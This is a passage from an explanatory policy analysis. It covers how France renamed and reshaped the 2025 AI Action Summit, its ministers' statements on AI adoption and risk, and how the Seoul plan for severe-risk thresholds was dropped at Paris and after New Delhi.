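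There is a good case for this. Most people will never read a safety evaluation, and official reassurance tends to work badly on those who distrust officials, but people can judge for themselves whether a translation tool works. Many were going to use AI whatever the government told them. In a survey reported by Acteurs publics, 13.5% of public employees said they used generative AI at work, sometimes secretly and on their own phones. The magazine's editor argued that bans or very strict rules would not hold, and that public bodies had to inform and train people. If people are using AI anyway, experience with good tools may teach them more than warnings.

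Daily use, however, is evidence about ordinary performance. A chatbot may translate a million letters correctly and still be able to help someone make a chemical weapon. Daily use is unlikely to reveal this because hardly any users will ever try. Severe risks depend on what a model can do in rare or hostile conditions, which only deliberate testing can establish. If public confidence grows only with visible benefits, it could be highest just when a more capable model has increased the risk.

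Some less dramatic harms are also hard to see, such as the slow loss of a skill when a tool brings immediate benefits. Cédric Villani, the mathematician and former deputy, had warned in December 2023 that people who let a machine write their code would have less reason to keep up their own skills, Brussels Signal reported.

In fairness to Ferrari, she put protection first, and by saying "also" she presented good experiences as an addition to it, not a replacement. She was discussing whether people would adopt AI, not whether the most advanced models are safe. The objection would be much stronger if France had only the benefits to show, but it was setting up a programme to evaluate advanced AI at the same time.

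Ferrari does not mention AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons, or models escaping human control, in any of these statements. The closest she came was the general reference to misuse on 5 June and her warnings in March about disinformation and foreign interference, for which the ministers did not plan thresholds.

Ferrari's silence on severe risks does not necessarily reflect a position. Answers in the Assembly last a couple of minutes and follow the deputy's question, and the speech on 5 June was for companies adopting AI. The economy ministry's written reply of 16 April, to a question headed "The dangers of artificial intelligence", does not mention these risks either. It covers jobs, the protection of minors and the EU's rules, because the deputy had asked about jobs and a Snapchat chatbot. None of the deputies who questioned Ferrari in these exchanges asked her about severe risks.

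## How France presented and shaped the next summit

France's summit already had its new name when the ministers met in Seoul. Leaders looked forward to the "AI Action Summit to be held in France" in the Seoul Declaration of 21 May, which the Australian Government reproduces. The ministers used the same title twice the next day. The agenda took longer to settle, and the clearest French explanation for dropping the word "safety" dates from July.

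### The new name

The change may have been very recent. Four days before the leaders' session, Bello was still calling the French meeting the third safety summit, although she apparently knew about the drafts.

French paperwork still used the old name that summer. The Ministère de l’économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024) lends an official, Vincent Divry, part-time to the secretariat of the 2025 "summit on the safety of artificial intelligence". This was probably a clerical lag, since France had endorsed the new title two months earlier.

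French leaders said little about the next summit in May. At the Élysée on 21 May, Macron called AI an "existential battle" for France and Europe, meaning that their ability to create wealth depended on it. Euronews reported that he wanted to fight it in five areas: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. He was describing French and European policy, not a summit programme. The French government did not mention the summit in its release on AI the next day.

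Soon after Seoul, CSIS reported that France had no official agenda yet, but that officials, whom it did not name, had said safety would be "only one of five topics". The think tank guessed from Macron's remarks that his five areas would feature more prominently than safety, which might become a subset of governance. The Paris summit did have five tracks, but governance was the only one of Macron's areas to get its own, and safety was not placed under it.

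On 29 May the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada interpreted the word "action" as a sign that France wanted concrete results. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, supported this interpretation on 19 July, when she said in a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024) that a third summit had to show people that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

Her second reason was that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so to prevent people from being "on the front foot". Her explanation is good evidence of what the organisers thought in July. They may have had the same reason in May, but it appears in no known French statement from that month.

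### Bouverot, Chappaz and Ferrari

Bouverot had co-chaired the commission that gave Macron its report on French AI policy in March 2024. According to *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024), a note from France to other EU governments, she was in charge of the preparations and reported to a steering committee with members from every continent. Five thematic envoys worked under her, each with an international group of governments, companies, researchers and civil society organisations. These groups had been working since June.

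The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* names the envoys: Martin Tisné for public-interest AI, Sana de Courcelles for the future of work, Roxanne Varza for innovation and culture, Guillaume Poupard for trust, and Henri Verdier for global governance. The foreign ministry coordinated the contributions of other ministries. Neither document gives the minister for digital affairs a specific role in drafting the agenda.

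Clara Chappaz took over Ferrari's brief in September, with artificial intelligence added to the job title. Her role in preparing the summit seems to have been mostly promotional. On 29 November she launched the "AI Convergence" challenges with Bouverot and Bruno Bonnell, the head of France 2030. The French government's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024) presented them as a way to show the vitality of research and industry. She travelled abroad before the summit and defended the results in the National Assembly afterwards.

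Ferrari's only documented part is a sentence at VivaTech on 22 May, in which she hoped the fair would provide ideas for the February meeting. She did not mention the summit two weeks later in her speech at Adopt AI, as Artefact published it. The working groups started while she was still in office, so she may well have been consulted. Her post was attached to the economy ministry, which lent Divry, but the ministry's order does not mention her, and the head of its audit service signed it. The Council note and the press kit also leave her out, but both date from after her departure.

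### From three themes to five tracks

The Paris organisers dropped safety, innovation and inclusivity as headings. The press kit lets readers trace most of what happened to the three themes.

| Seoul theme | Closest Paris tracks | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Trust | Open technical tools, common standards, work on cybersecurity, malicious use and disinformation, and a review of companies' existing promises |
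| Innovation | Innovation and culture; future of work | Faster adoption, infrastructure, respect for copyright, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| Inclusivity | Public-interest AI; global governance | Shared data and open tools, and a bigger role for countries outside existing AI initiatives |

Inclusivity gained the most. The organisers counted seven countries that took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none. Bouverot said in a podcast interview that public-interest AI was the main deliverable. She wanted to be able to tell people in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia that they could participate, and to help them with computing power, data and practical training. Her aim was much closer to the Seoul text than Ferrari's programme of inclusion within France was.

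Separately, Macron had announced €10 million on 21 May 2024 for public debates and AI "cafés" around France. Chappaz was still promoting the cafés in March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She had just visited a hospital where the youngest junior doctors used AI to plan their rosters, while some of their colleagues did not use it at all.

Innovation remained central, and France was more open about its economic purpose. A few days before the summit, Bouverot told deputies that one aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. The future of work, which the Seoul ministers had covered in a sentence or two on retraining, had its own track. Bouverot thought AI would change perhaps 80% of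 jobs, and that employers could not manage this "against the unions".

Energy had also come under the innovation theme at Seoul. Paris had no energy track, but the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists environmentally friendlier AI as one of the summit's three major objectives. The other two were wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI" and effective, inclusive governance.

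Poupard's track on trust covered safety, and involved more than 20 governments, around 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. The organisers wrote that the summit's deliverables would address "serious risks that could result from malicious use", a phrase that could cover chemical and biological weapons. They did not mention models evading human oversight, the other severe risk that ministers had singled out in Seoul.

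French officials also tended to see risk more in how AI was used than in the models themselves. In July Bouverot said that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were not critical systems, because losing access to one was annoying but would not delay a flight. She thought special procedures were needed for the use of AI in particular industries, such as aviation. Chappaz told deputies that the EU's AI Act was meant to regulate uses rather than the technology itself, and that France had taken this position when negotiating it.

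That approach works well for an AI system that schedules aircraft maintenance, but less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon. That use belongs to no industry and has no regulator, and the person responsible will not ask for approval. Judging by their text, this is probably why the Seoul ministers wanted to define dangerous capabilities. A summit that focused on uses had less need for capability thresholds.

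In a note to the Council dated 26 November, eleven weeks before the summit, France proposed three main deliverables: a platform for open and inclusive AI, better information and standards for sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. Trust was one of the five topics, but the examples given for it were tools against cyberattacks and disinformation and standards for identifying AI-generated content. France did not mention severe-risk thresholds in the note.

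### What happened to the Seoul deadline

The ministers had wanted proposals on thresholds ready to consider before the Paris summit. There is no sign that governments presented any. The press kit does not list them among the expected results, and the final statement does not mention them. Officials may have exchanged drafts privately, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds had appeared by January 2026.

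Other organisations did, or tried to start, the work that governments had planned. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, and the non-profit Safe AI Forum launched working groups and asked for public comments, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In January 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit helping with the summit's public consultation, published a report calling for concrete thresholds to supplement the companies' promises.

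The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made the most direct appeal to the organisers in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. It proposed interim thresholds based on whether a model could help synthesise biological agents, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code, combined with a limit on the computing power used in training. Experts could turn these into numbers later. CFG argued that imperfect thresholds were better than none while the science matured, and noted that regulators in radiology and food safety rely on expert consensus where data are scarce.

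CFG quoted Bouverot's call to "move to concrete actions" and presented thresholds as one such action. This was fair, because she had objected to more voluntary promises, and a common threshold is closer to the standards she said should replace them.

Other Seoul plans went better. The final International AI Safety Report came out about a week before the summit, as ministers had hoped. The companies had a mixed record, with six fully meeting their Seoul commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

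The organisers had promised to "take stock" of these commitments in Paris. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that none of the companies presented its safety framework there. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead.

### The Paris statement

The text that the Prime Minister of Canada published has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories said the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for progress on international cooperation and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency.

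"Note" is about the weakest verb the signatories could have used, since noting the commitments does not mean welcoming them. The signatories did not mention frontier AI, dangerous capabilities, weapons or the loss of human oversight, and set no new date for the work on thresholds. They were more specific about a public-interest AI platform, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and the network of observatories on jobs.

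The Canadian list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 and did not explain the difference. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* said that around a hundred countries had called for greater coordination, but that figure is closer to the number of countries that took part.

CSIS called the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the series, comparing it with 11 signatories at Seoul, the figure for the leaders' declaration. The Seoul ministerial statement is the fairer comparison, and it had 28 signatories, including the EU. Of its 27 countries, 21 also signed in Paris. The other six, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States, are missing from the Canadian list of signatories.

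Paris therefore added 37 countries, but 22 of them were members of the EU, which had already signed at Seoul. The other 15 included China, Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Cambodia. This was a real gain, especially because of China, but smaller than the totals suggest.

The two most prominent refusals had different reasons. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Agence Europe reported that the British government cited the "national interest". In January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had said that Britain would follow its own path and test AI before regulating it.

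The United States gave no official reason. CSIS heard that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech, so it is unlikely that Washington wanted a stronger section on safety.

The British objection is closer to the one safety organisations made, though not quite the same. "National security" could include AI-assisted weapons, but the spokesperson did not mention thresholds. Chappaz told deputies that Britain had been closely involved in the preparatory work and that France still hoped to win it over.

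### The argument over the change of emphasis

The best argument for the French agenda is that AI will affect the countries that were absent from earlier talks, whether or not they build it, and they have little reason to accept rules written by the few countries that do. Bouverot said countries without a testing institute were asking what was going on. She also doubted that a summit about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and frontier models would mean anything to most citizens, who wanted to know what AI could do about cancer, education or the climate.

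Her interviewer raised another problem with the earlier summits, which was that voluntary commitments "basically" meant nobody was checking. France could answer that it produced something more tangible. Chappaz cited a coalition for sustainable AI and Current AI, a foundation with an initial €400 million for open AI models and high-impact projects. Bruno Fuchs, chair of the Assembly's foreign affairs committee, had mentioned €2.5 billion over five years for the foundation, so most of the money was still to come.

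Some outsiders agreed. eTrade for all, an international partnership on e-commerce and development, called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate between AI's risks and the public good. The Brussels think tank EPC was worried about the future of global AI safety, but its paper *The Paris Summit* still called Macron's ambitions "commendable".

In a memo after the summit, the French Foreign Ministry wrote that both the most extreme risks and already visible abuses, such as deepfakes and fraud, called for an ambitious international response. One deepfake scam had cost a company in Hong Kong $26 million. A government would find it hard to justify discussing what future models might do while ignoring such cases.

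Safety is also an argument for a wide summit. Someone could develop or misuse a dangerous model in a country that had never joined the talks, and the organisers wanted common standards to prevent fragmentation. Getting China to sign a joint text, even a vague one, could be a first step.

Critics replied that the summits had been useful because they were narrow. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, described the summits' original ambitions as building a scientific consensus on frontier risks, giving companies a venue to present and improve their safety frameworks, and working towards cooperation on cross-border dangers. Other international bodies were already discussing development, jobs and the environment, but it was not obvious who would take over the work on severe risks if the summits stopped doing it.

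CSIS noted that frontier models had become far more capable since Bletchley, which increased the need for guardrails. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement. Its co-founder Max Tegmark said in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that such pledges were "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". He wanted the summit to address the findings of the International AI Safety Report and to turn the voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems and share the results.

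Tegmark wanted binding requirements, but about a hundred countries were unlikely to agree on them, especially with Vance representing the United States. The ministers' plan at Seoul was much more modest. It required only proposals, which some of the 28 signatories could have drafted without persuading China or anyone else.

The critics are right on this narrower point. The case for inclusion explains why France added topics, but a summit with five tracks and a week of events had room for a paper on thresholds, and the track on trust was an obvious place for it. France chose the priorities and deserves much of the blame for leaving it out, but not all. South Korea and Britain had begun to widen the agenda at Seoul, and any of the other signatories could have brought a proposal to Paris, including Britain, which had publicized the agreement on thresholds more than anyone.

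The French emphasis on results also had a drawback. Some European officials told CSIS that, given the lack of tangible outcomes, they were thinking of asking to end the summits and return to existing forums, including those at the UN. India still hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Thresholds after New Delhi

Governments still had no common severe-risk thresholds several months after New Delhi, as far as the research literature shows. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* described intolerable-risk thresholds and red lines as an "emerging area" and traced the work on them to Seoul. It found that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for biological weapons identified the right concern but lacked the numbers needed to enforce a rule consistently. The ministers' phrase, "meaningfully assist", also lacks those numbers.

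Researchers are trying to replace such phrases with probabilities. A civil society campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, has signatories around the world. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* addresses cyberattacks, which the Seoul ministers did not mention. It recommends combining tests of a model's capabilities with analysis of likely attackers and the damage they could do.
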